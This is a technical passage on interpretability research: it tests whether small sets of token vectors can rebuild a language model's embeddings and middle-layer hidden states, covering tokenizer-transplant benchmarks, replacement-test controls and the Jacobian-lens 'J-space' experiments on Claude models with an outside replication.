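The harder of the two main experiments gave Mistral NeMo (12 billion parameters) the vocabulary of Llama 3. About 71,000 of Llama 3's 128,000 tokens were already in Mistral NeMo's vocabulary. One simple baseline gave every missing token the average embedding, and another gave every missing token a vector of zeros. MMLU consists of exam questions, ARC-Challenge of science questions and GSM8K of school maths problems. The last column measures how well the model predicts Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

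| Missing embeddings | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | WikiText, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and tokenizer | 64.5% | 58.1% | 55.9% | 0.530 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 8 | 61.3% | 51.8% | 12.9% | 0.780 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 32 | 61.6% | 52.4% | 13.0% | 0.805 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 64 | 62.2% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 0.742 |
| Average embedding | 59.4% | 49.7% | 5.2% | 0.899 |
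| Zeros | 58.5% | 49.5% | 3.3% | 0.988 |

On MMLU, using 64 tokens closed a little over half of the gap between the average embedding and the original model. Eight tokens were enough for most of that gain. More tokens can only improve the fit to the donor's embeddings, but results on WikiText got worse between k = 8 and k = 32, so a closer fit in one model doesn't always carry over to another.

The second experiment is a much weaker test of the algorithm. It gave Llama 3.2 1B the vocabulary of Qwen 2.5, and the two shared about 110,000 tokens, including almost all the English ones that the benchmarks use. The original model scored 36.7% on MMLU. With matching pursuit it scored 36.4% whether k was 8, 32 or 256, and it scored the same with both baselines. ARC-Challenge scores didn't change with any of the three methods. The baseline that used zeros for the missing tokens did as well as matching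 pursuit, which suggests that the benchmarks hardly depend on those tokens.

A plausible cause of the collapse on GSM8K is how the tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 has 1,110 number tokens of up to three digits, while Mistral NeMo and Qwen 2.5 have only the ten digits, so they have no single token for "123". Goddard and Fernandes Neto checked this by giving Qwen 2.5 7B the vocabulary of Mistral NeMo, which splits numbers the same way. GSM8K fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. They count this as a success for matching pursuit, but using the average embedding instead scored 79.0%, and using zeros scored 77.8%. The result supports their explanation of the collapse, but the maths was probably preserved because the digits kept their original embeddings.

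The sample reconstructions with k = 8 are partly readable. The Chinese token for "experts" becomes 0.166 "experts" + 0.163 "expert" + 0.125 "Scientists", plus Chinese tokens for teachers, directors, policy, consulting and assets. The reconstruction of the token for "fluorine" includes "fluoride" and "lithium", but also −0.103 "ann" and −0.098 "dynam". The coefficients are small. If the eight vectors for "experts" were perpendicular to each other and as long as the target, they would capture only about 13% of its squared length. Overlap between the vectors of related words could raise that figure considerably. Benchmark scores don't directly measure how close the reconstructions are, because they also depend on how often the rebuilt tokens occur.

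Rebuilding an embedding is also easier than rebuilding a hidden state from a middle layer. The embedding comes from the same matrix as the dictionary, and a large vocabulary usually contains the token's translations, spelling variants and related words. By the middle layers, the attention and feed-forward blocks have added many vectors that need not resemble any token's embedding. In Claude models, gradient pursuit with Jacobian-lens vectors never captured more than 10% of the variance of middle-layer states.

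## How to test whether k tokens can replace a hidden state

A few tokens that capture only 10% of a hidden state might still preserve all of what the later layers use, or none of it. A replacement test checks this by substituting the reconstruction from those tokens for the hidden state and measuring how the model's output changes. Researchers routinely test sparse autoencoders this way, and the procedure works equally well with a dictionary of token vectors.

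### Running the test

1. Choose a layer, a dictionary, the positions to replace and a set of texts. Include some tasks that depend on information earlier in the text. Kuleshova and colleagues found that a model can lose the ability to use a passage while its average loss stays close to normal.
2. Run the unmodified model and save its output probabilities.
3. At each chosen position, build the reconstruction $\hat h$ from k dictionary vectors.
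4. Overwrite $h$ with $\hat h$ and run the remaining layers as usual.
5. Record the accuracy on the tasks, the loss on ordinary text and the change in the output probabilities.
6. Repeat for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to d.

Orthogonal matching pursuit reduces the computation needed for the last step, because a single run to k = d also produces the reconstruction for every smaller k. Several layers are worth testing, because results can vary by layer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the states of Qwen3-1.7B one layer at a time. The model kept most of its performance when they replaced either of the first two layers' states, did much worse for the next few layers, and gradually improved again for deeper ones.

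The usual measure of the change in probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives token t the probability $p_t$ and the modified one gives it $q_t$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{t=1}^{V} p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

This is zero only if every probability is unchanged. Accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes much less certain, and the average loss can stay the same when better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others.

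Papers often convert the loss into a score between two reference points, the original loss and the loss after replacing every state with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{k}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The loss can rise substantially even when the score is near 1. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, reports a score of 0.947 for a sparse autoencoder with k = 64 at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The original loss is 3.44, and the loss with zeros is 12.73, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens (10.8). The score therefore corresponds to a loss of about 3.93, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 39%. The same rise in loss at layer 1 would score only 0.91, because the loss with zeros is lower there (8.93). It is safer to publish the raw losses with the score.

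### The mean and the length

The hidden states at a given layer usually share a large common component. Suppose the mean state has length 9 and a typical state differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 3. A reconstruction that always returns the mean then captures 90% of the typical state's squared length without preserving anything about the text.

One solution is to compute the mean $\mu$ on separate texts, approximate $h - \mu$ with k tokens and add $\mu$ back:

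$$\hat h = \mu + D_S c_S$$

Explained variance compares the error of this reconstruction with the error of always returning the mean. The reconstruction includes the mean, which is not built from the k tokens, so testing whether k tokens alone can replace the state requires a second run without the mean.

Least squares also shortens the vector. Without the mean, the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so a reconstruction that captures 25% of the squared length is half as long as $h$. In GPT-2 and most newer models, each block takes a normalised copy of the state as input but adds its output to the state itself. In this example, replacing $h$ therefore makes the outputs of later blocks twice as large relative to the state they are added to.

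Multiplying $\hat h$ by $\lVert h\rVert / \lVert \hat h\rVert$ restores the original length without changing the direction. In this example, it raises the squared error from 75% of $\lVert h\rVert^2$ to 100%, so the explained share falls from 25% to zero, but the model may well perform better with the rescaled state. Both versions are therefore worth testing. Rescaling uses one extra number from the original state, its length, so reconstructions from the comparison dictionaries must be rescaled too.

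### One position, every position, every layer

Suppose a researcher replaces only the state at the last word of "The capital of France is". Later attention blocks can still read the original state at "France" and recover information the replacement lost. So if the model answers "Paris", the replacement may have preserved the relevant information, or later attention blocks may have recovered it from the state at "France".

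Replacing the hidden states at every position in one layer ensures that everything later layers receive about the text passes through the reconstructions, because those layers have no direct access to earlier states. It is best to treat the first token separately, because losing its attention-sink vector would damage the model's output for reasons unrelated to the words.

Replacing the hidden state at every layer is an even stricter test, because anything the k tokens don't capture is lost before the next layer. If a state is already a combination of ten tokens and the next block adds a vector that takes two more to describe, a limit of ten discards part of the new state. These losses accumulate over the layers.

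When a test replaces hidden states at several layers, the researcher has to compute each layer's reconstructions during the run, from the states that earlier replacements have altered. If the researcher computes them all from an undisturbed run and replaces every position, each replacement overwrites the errors from the previous ones, so the output is the same as if only the last of these layers had been replaced.

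### How much a random dictionary explains

With tens of thousands of vectors to choose from, some will point roughly towards any given state by chance. To find out how well the best of them does, take a state $h$ of length 1 and a random direction $v$, also of length 1. The share that $v$ explains is $(v \cdot h)^2$, which averages 1/d. Large values are rare:

$$P(v \cdot h \ge t) \le e^{-dt^2/2}$$

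Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use this bound to show how unlikely a random direction is to match a given feature. For the best of V directions, multiply the bound by V, which gives the most directions one should expect to reach $t$. This number drops to one when

$$V e^{-dt^2/2} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t^2 = \frac{2 \ln V}{d}$$

For GPT-2 Small this is 2 × 10.8/768, or 2.8%. The bound slightly overstates the chance of large values, so the actual average is closer to 2.4%. A single direction chosen without looking at the state explains 0.13%. The baseline is lower for Qwen3.5-9B (0.61%) and Gemma 4 31B (0.46%) because they are wider, and width affects the baseline much more than vocabulary size does. The baseline applies to every hidden state because random directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the space.

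Each further random direction adds at most about as much as the first, so in a model with the vocabulary and width of Llama-3.1-8B, 25 of them could explain up to roughly 14% of the variance. By comparison, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that token vectors, typically no more than 25, explain at most 10% of the variance for Claude models. Anthropic doesn't publish the width of these models, so outsiders can't work out how far this is above chance, if at all. For larger k, running the same search on a random dictionary is easier than calculating the baseline.

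### Controls

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| k = d | whether the code rebuilds and inserts the vector correctly |
| Average state at every position | whether the task needs anything specific from this layer |
| Random dictionary of V vectors | whether any dictionary of this size would do |
| Random tokens from the real dictionary | whether it matters which tokens the search selects |
| Shuffled token labels | whether the readable list of words could be a coincidence |
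| Learned dictionary with the same k | whether k vectors of any kind are enough |

When k = d, with a full-rank dictionary and exact refits, the outputs should match the original model's apart from rounding. If they don't, the code may be inserting the reconstruction into the wrong layer or dropping weak directions. The outputs would also match if the code never inserted anything. Inserting the average state instead tests for this error, because it should change the outputs.

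**The average state** is the reconstruction from the mean alone, with no tokens. If the model does a task almost as well with it, the task is a weak test of the tokens. Goddard and Fernandes Neto's transplant into Llama 3.2 1B had this problem, because filling the missing embeddings with zeros did as well as rebuilding them.

**A random dictionary.** Random directions spread evenly over the space are the easiest baseline to beat. A stricter baseline draws random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the token vectors. These share the real dictionary's large common component and well-covered directions but don't correspond to tokens. If they do as well as the token vectors, only the mean and covariance of the token dictionary matter.

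Korznikov and colleagues show how strong such baselines can be. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 directions, an average of 160 of them active at a time. In some versions, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the part of the network that chooses among them. The fully trained version explained 85% of the variance, compared with 43% for evenly spread random directions and 57% for random directions with the covariance of the hidden states. So at k = 160, explaining half the variance is not evidence that a dictionary's directions are meaningful.

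Random controls can also overturn results measured with probes. *A Bag of Concepts?* trained probes to read information about entities from the part of a hidden state that Jacobian-lens vectors could rebuild. The best score across a wide range of settings was 0.645, below the 0.678 to 0.724 for a random subspace of the same size.

**Random tokens.** The researcher keeps the real dictionary, picks k tokens at random and refits the coefficients. The random tokens should be about as common as the ones the search selected, because token vectors partly encode frequency. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses a frequency-matched baseline to judge whether groups of tokens recur when a learned dictionary is retrained, comparing each match with the matches of 500 random groups of similar frequency.

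**Shuffled labels.** Shuffling the labels can't change the reconstruction, so this control belongs in a separate test, in which a person or another model tries to infer something about the text from the selected words. Swapping lists between examples of the same task is better than shuffling the whole vocabulary, because the lists remain plausible. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) did this with lists of 50 tokens read from DeepSeek V3's hidden states. The judge's top answer was right in 74.6% of 350 cases with the correct lists, and in 0.6% with swapped lists. The correct lists therefore contained information about their own examples, although this doesn't show that the model used it.

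**A learned dictionary.** A sparse autoencoder that keeps exactly k directions shows roughly how well k vectors can do when they are trained on the layer. Mendoza-Smith trained one with k = 64 on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions. Its reconstructions recovered 0.983 of the loss. If 64 tokens did far worse at the same layer, the cause would be the choice of token vectors rather than the limit of 64. The autoencoder has the advantage of training on the states, while the token dictionary usually has many more vectors to choose from.

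*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from real hidden states of the layer itself, each labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. It adds a state whenever the existing entries reconstruct that state badly, and uses matching pursuit to find the combinations. On Pythia models, replacing hidden states with their reconstructions raised the model's loss about as much as using a sparse autoencoder, or slightly more, but on Gemma 2 it did substantially worse. Like token embeddings, the dictionary entries have readable labels, but they avoid the problem that a token's embedding may use different coordinates from a middle layer.

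### Why explained variance and performance disagree

Explained variance weights all squared error equally, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Losing a short component can therefore ruin the output even when losing a longer one would be harmless.

In Mendoza-Smith's results, two models had the same relative reconstruction error but recovered different shares of the loss. To save memory, one version of the autoencoder allowed each dictionary vector only seven non-zero numbers. At layer 12 of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, its error was 76% as long as the state, so the reconstruction captured only about 42% of the squared length. It recovered 0.828 of the loss in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.608 in Llama-3.2-1B. Within a single model, He and colleagues found that doubling the number of active directions from about 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained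 variance but generally improved the loss.

A few very large dimensions can make explained variance almost meaningless. Suppose a model has width 768, and one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 while the others each have a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 10,000 + 767. A reconstruction that gets the large coordinate exactly right and sets the other 767 to their means explains 93% of the variance, while one that does the reverse explains only 7%.

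Unusually long states have a similar effect when researchers pool the errors over all positions. If the first of 128 tokens has a state 50 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 95% of the total squared length. Subtracting the mean doesn't solve this, because it removes only what all positions share. Researchers can make the error figure more informative by leaving out the first token, reporting the median over positions, or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring the error. Each of these helps, but researchers still need the performance test, because even rescaled coordinates may not affect the model's output equally.

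A dictionary can also explain a high share of the variance without containing the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. In the simpler setting, where every direction was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, with one of the three matching only 3 of the 3,200.

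### What success supports

Success at large k is weak evidence, because a few hundred vectors of almost any kind can approximate a hidden state in a model as narrow as GPT-2 Small. If random dictionaries also succeed at small k, the test is probably too easy, perhaps because the model can recover the information from other positions.

Suppose instead that ten tokens preserve performance at every position of a layer, while ten vectors from a random dictionary with the same covariance do not. This is good evidence that token directions are privileged, meaning that later layers can work from combinations of them much better than from combinations of the random vectors. The result is less surprising in the earliest and latest layers, because the state just after the embedding step is close to the input token's embedding, and training has shaped the state near the end to give likely next tokens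 high scores through $W_U$. A simple check is to rerun the test with the current input token and the model's predicted next token removed from the dictionary. Success in the middle layers without those two tokens would be much more interesting.

Even this result would not show that the names of the tokens describe what the model uses, because relabelling the vectors would not change the result. To test the names, a researcher can move the coefficient of "France" in the reconstruction to "Italy" and leave the other tokens alone. If the names are right, the answer to a question about the capital should change from "Paris" to "Rome", while answers that don't depend on the country should stay the same. The researcher has to make this prediction before the experiment, and swapping "France" for an unrelated token should not have the same effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace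 in Language Models* reports swaps of this kind in Claude models.

Swaps also need a random dictionary for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark in which an edit to the representation of "Paris" should change the city's country to Japan, for example, but not the language its people speak. The ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.72, and versions with random directions still scored about 0.56. However, a training step in that benchmark selects which parts to exchange, so it can find a useful set among directions that mean nothing individually. Exchanging two tokens named in advance prevents this, so it is a stricter test of the names.

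### What failure supports

Failure at small k is harder to interpret, because the states may have a simple structure that the test can't detect. Many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no single token. If replacement works for states about concepts with one-token names but fails for states about other concepts, the failure probably comes from the vocabulary.

The dictionary may also be wrong for the layer, because a middle layer may use different coordinates from the model's input and output. *J-CoT* (2026) addresses this with a separate dictionary of token vectors for each layer, built from the average effect of that layer's states on the final ones. If plain embeddings fail, a researcher can repeat the test with such a dictionary or with labelled hidden states from the same layer.

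Poor selection can cause failure even with a good dictionary. When Mendoza-Smith kept the dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B fixed and replaced the autoencoder's own one-step choice with orthogonal matching pursuit, the recovered loss rose from 0.608 to 0.726. So if the top k tokens of a readout fail, a better search is worth trying before giving up.

The learned dictionary helps to distinguish these cases from a general limit on compression. If it succeeds with the same k where tokens fail, the problem lies with the token vectors or the way the search selects them. If it also fails, the layer may be hard to compress, or the dictionary's training may have gone wrong. At layer 5 of Pythia-70M, even Mendoza-Smith's ordinary sparse autoencoder gave a higher loss than replacing the states with zeros, so a failure of k tokens there would be little evidence against using token vectors.

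## Results for hidden states in the middle layers

A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no experiment that replaces middle-layer hidden states with combinations of k token vectors and plots task performance against k. The number of tokens a middle layer would need is therefore an open question. The closest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic researchers split internal vectors of Claude models into a part built from a few token vectors and a remainder, then changed each part separately.

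### The Jacobian lens

A middle layer may not use the same coordinates as $E$ or $W_U$, so the Jacobian lens derives a separate set of token vectors for each layer from that layer's effect on the output.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes $h^{\ell}_s$, the hidden state at layer ℓ and position s. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at position s and at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effect on each final state is linear, and a d by d matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it. The lens averages these matrices over positions and prompts:

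$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; s' \ge s,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{s'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{s}}\right]$$

The team used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. To read a state, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual final steps:

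$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big)$$

Token t's vector at layer ℓ is $v_t = J_\ell^{\top} W_t$, where $W_t$ is its output vector. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) multiplies the learned factors of the final normalisation into $W_t$ before computing $v_t$. It also shows that $v_t$ is the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts.

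For example, consider a toy model with the output vectors "cat" = (1, 0), "tax" = (0, 1) and "blue" = (1, 1), whose remaining layers only rotate each state by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The middle-layer state (1, −3) becomes (3, 1), and the model gives "blue" the highest score. The logit lens applied to (1, −3) ranks "cat" first. The Jacobian-lens vectors are (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), and their dot products with (1, −3) are 3, 1 and 4, the same as the model's final scores.

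Real layers aren't linear, so the derivatives differ from text to text, and some effects cancel in the average. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the lens misses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives formally that the lens favours directions that grow through the layers and affect the output in a similar way across texts and across distances between tokens. This suits the team's aim of finding what a state makes the model more likely to output in general, but the lens can miss content whose role differs between contexts.

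### Why the J-space is not a span

A layer has V of these vectors in d dimensions, so they are overcomplete, and the team reports that they typically have full rank. When they do, every hidden state lies in their span, by the exactness proof. Defining the model's verbal workspace as that span would therefore put every hidden state in the workspace.

The team instead defines the J-space as the set of all non-negative combinations of at most k of the vectors. The J-space part of a state is the nearest point in this set, which the team approximates with gradient pursuit. The team calls the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and usually keeps k at 25 or below.

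A commenter on the LessWrong post *A global workspace in language models* points out that the J-space is not a vector space, despite its name. If two states are each built from 25 tokens and share none, their sum generally needs 50. The paper's formal definition is also confusing because it measures distances by projecting onto the spans of k vectors, which would allow negative coefficients. Projecting this way captures at least as much of a state as using only nonnegative coefficients.

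### How many tokens, and how much of the state

The number 25 comes from comparing Jacobian-lens vectors with random directions. At each position and layer, the team approximated the state with K lens vectors and recorded how much each increase in K improved the fit, then did the same with an equally large set of random directions. The occupancy of the J-space is the value of K at which another lens vector improves the fit less than another random direction does. The median occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 across most of the rest. This middle band runs from about 38 to 92 on the team's scale, which numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth.

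Occupancy counts the vectors that beat chance, but together they may still leave most of the state unexplained. To measure how much they explain, the team set K to the median occupancy at each of five layers. The lens vectors explained more variance than the random directions, but the difference never exceeded 10%. The paper's methods section describes this limit as a share of the total variance, but the measurement subtracts what the random directions explain, so the total share explained by the lens vectors must be higher.

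How much higher depends on the unpublished width of the Claude models. For open models, the baseline of about $2 \ln V / d$ per random vector gives these rough upper limits on what chance explains:

| Model | 16 random vectors | 25 random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 12% |

If a Claude model had the vocabulary and width of Gemma 4 31B, its 25 lens vectors would explain at most about 22% of the variance, 12% by chance and 10% beyond chance.

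A stricter control, such as random directions with the covariance of the hidden states, might also lower the occupancy. A lens vector would have to add more to exceed this control, so the count would probably stop below 25.

Many token vectors can stand for one category, so 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. The team gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked the readout at each comma, counting a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

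Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, had similarly suspected that the method might inflate the number, because several tokens can describe aspects of one object or scene. They make this argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of three invited responses.

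### Swapping the small part and the rest

The team's main tool for testing whether the J-space matters is a swap. To exchange token s for token t, it puts their lens vectors into a matrix $M = [v_s\ v_t]$ and computes the state's two coordinates, $c = M^{+}h$. It then exchanges them:

$$h' = h + M\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here σ swaps the two entries of c, so coordinates of 3 and 1 become 1 and 3. The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

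In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. When it had chosen soccer, swapping the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at all positions made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

Another direction that encodes the same concept might work equally well. To check, the team built concept vectors without the lens. For soccer, for instance, it recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. The team then used gradient pursuit to split each concept vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. The team repeated the swaps with each part, after scaling all the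 changes to the same length.

A second experiment tested reasoning with an unstated middle step. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's top answer from 8 to 6. The team again built a vector for each middle step without the lens, using prompts that imply the same step in different ways. It split each vector into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder.

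| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: matching answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, so later layers couldn't write the new concept back into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which means the remainder influenced the answer mainly by changing what later layers wrote into the J-space.

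The variance shares alone would not have distinguished the lens vectors from random ones. Random vectors might explain 6–7% of the variance with k = 16, or 10–15% with k = 25, if Claude's width is close to that of the open models in the earlier table. The J-space part stands out for its effect on the answers.

The naming experiment scaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same length, so the 59% and 5% compare how effective the two directions are at equal length. In the concept vector, the J-space part has 6.5% of the squared length, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is 97% as long. Equal scaling therefore makes the J-space part nearly four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it is in the concept vector. The test with fixed coordinates is better evidence that the model depends on the J-space, because the remainder failed there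 even at the length that had given it some effect.

The model's weights partly explain how such a small part can matter. The team fed single directions into the next feed-forward block and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, the output for lens vectors was up to about ten times as long as for typical random directions. At that ratio, a component a quarter as long as the full vector could still contribute more than the other 97%. The team cautions that the measurement is approximate, since a block's response to a direction also depends on the rest of the state.

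A lens vector for "spider" might also work only because it overlaps with the vector for "8". The team tested this by swapping the final answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If they had worked only through overlap with the answer's vector, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

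Swaps also fail often. The team exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another in prompts about capitals, continents and similar facts. The answer matching the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Country swaps nearly always worked, month swaps sometimes did, and number swaps never did at normal strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens' vectors.

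### What survives without the J-space

The team also deleted J-space content. At every position, across a range of layers, it removed the hidden state's components along the ten most strongly active lens vectors. It kept the components for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the deletion would affect internal reasoning more than the choice of the next word. The strongest version covered the widest range of layers.

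On two-step questions that the intact model almost always answered correctly, this version brought accuracy close to zero. Results on a set of 14 tasks varied widely:

| Effect of deleting the top ten | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging grammaticality, picking the odd one out |
| Worse than the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 | two-step questions, analogies, translation, summaries, trivia, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |

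Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The team thinks this is because the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

A separate test suggests that the size of the change doesn't fully explain the damage. When Claude models described their own stream of consciousness, deleting the top ten vectors from the first third of the middle band made their language much more detached and mechanical. Other changes of the same size left it close to normal.

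These deletions remove a few token vectors and keep the rest of the state. Swaps also keep the rest, whereas a replacement test keeps only a few token vectors. The results therefore show that a small part of the state is necessary for some kinds of reporting and reasoning, but not that this part would be enough without the other 90% or so.

Some results suggest that a few token coordinates don't hold all the information in a middle-layer hidden state. In one experiment, researchers swapped the "Spanish" coordinate for the "French" one while Sonnet processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The information behind these abilities must have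 survived outside the swapped coordinates.

Sonnet can continue a passage with line breaks at roughly the right column, which requires some count of the characters. No number tokens appeared in the lens readout while it did this, and swapping the coordinates of the forties for those of the sixties didn't move the break. When the team asked for the number of characters, number tokens appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

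Verb tense gives a similar result. A linear probe with its J-space part removed responded strongly to real past-tense sentences, but "past" ranked low in the lens output. Rebuilding the hidden state for such a sentence from only its top-ranked lens vectors would probably lose the tense, even though the model uses it to choose the next word.

### Early layers and concepts without a token

In the first third of the layers, the lens readouts are mostly noise, and the lens vectors fall largely within a small number of dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open whether these layers hold nothing a model could put into words or hold something that an average of derivatives across so many later layers fails to detect.

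Training a lens on the model's predictions doesn't solve the problem. The tuned lens learns a matrix and a fixed vector for each layer to make its readouts match the model's final output. In the early layers, the matrix barely changed the state, and nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the fixed vector. That vector is the same for every state in a layer, so it carries no information about the text.

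An experiment with token mixtures, which doesn't rely on the lens, shows a change at about the same depth. In 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the team replaced the input embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)E_B + \alpha E_A$. They measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as α rose. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country's state, then switched abruptly to the other's at some value of α. An even mixture of two tokens at the input therefore doesn't stay even in the middle layers.

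The lens shows concepts without a single token only as fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". The team built a second dictionary for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. For each word w, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally complete. The team averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, subtracted the overall mean μ and corrected for the covariance Σ of the states:

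$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. On two-step questions, the ordinary lens got much worse as the name of the middle step grew longer, while this dictionary performed about equally well at every length. Its faults included showing the final answer too early and repeatedly listing a few irrelevant words.

In a more ambitious version, one trained model proposes free-form phrases for a hidden state of Haiku 4.5, another turns each phrase into a vector, and non-negative least squares fits the coefficients. The phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight, so this figure isn't comparable with the 10% above. There are also far more phrases than tokens to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ four-token sequences, and if each had a random vector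 at that model's width, the best ten could explain up to about 23% of the variance by chance. The actual search covers only a tiny fraction of those sequences, so chance would contribute less in practice, but the calculation shows why more expressive dictionaries need stronger controls.

Even a dictionary with the right words represents a state only as a list, so a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. At some positions, the team couldn't make sense of the top tokens at all.

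### Replications and criticism

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated parts of the study with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes the replication in an invited response in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues. Nanda's group computed the lens from only 25 texts, which Anthropic's tests suggest is enough for most purposes.

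Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named, and instructing the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Reading and swapping both worked in tests with several languages. Tests of arithmetic and of planning rhymes failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The most important difference between Qwen and Claude is in the two-step questions. Swapping the middle step had an effect in Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the middle step worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related vectors. If so, Qwen might combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital, without first identifying the country. These swaps therefore don't show that the lens vector carries a separate reasoning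 step in Qwen.

Nanda is still convinced by the main claim that models keep intermediate concepts in a kind of working memory. He regards the lens as a rough way to access that memory and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He also expects these errors to matter more when swapping or deleting concepts than when reading them, because an intervention also changes the state along the erroneous part of the vector.

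The replication also shows how much a token dictionary depends on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These appeared in the readout at ambiguous sentences, puns and crossword clues. Pushing the states away from these tokens' vectors made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, though removing the vectors had little effect. A dictionary built from an English vocabulary without such tokens would have no comparable entries, even if the model represented the same thing. Nanda describes these findings as preliminary.

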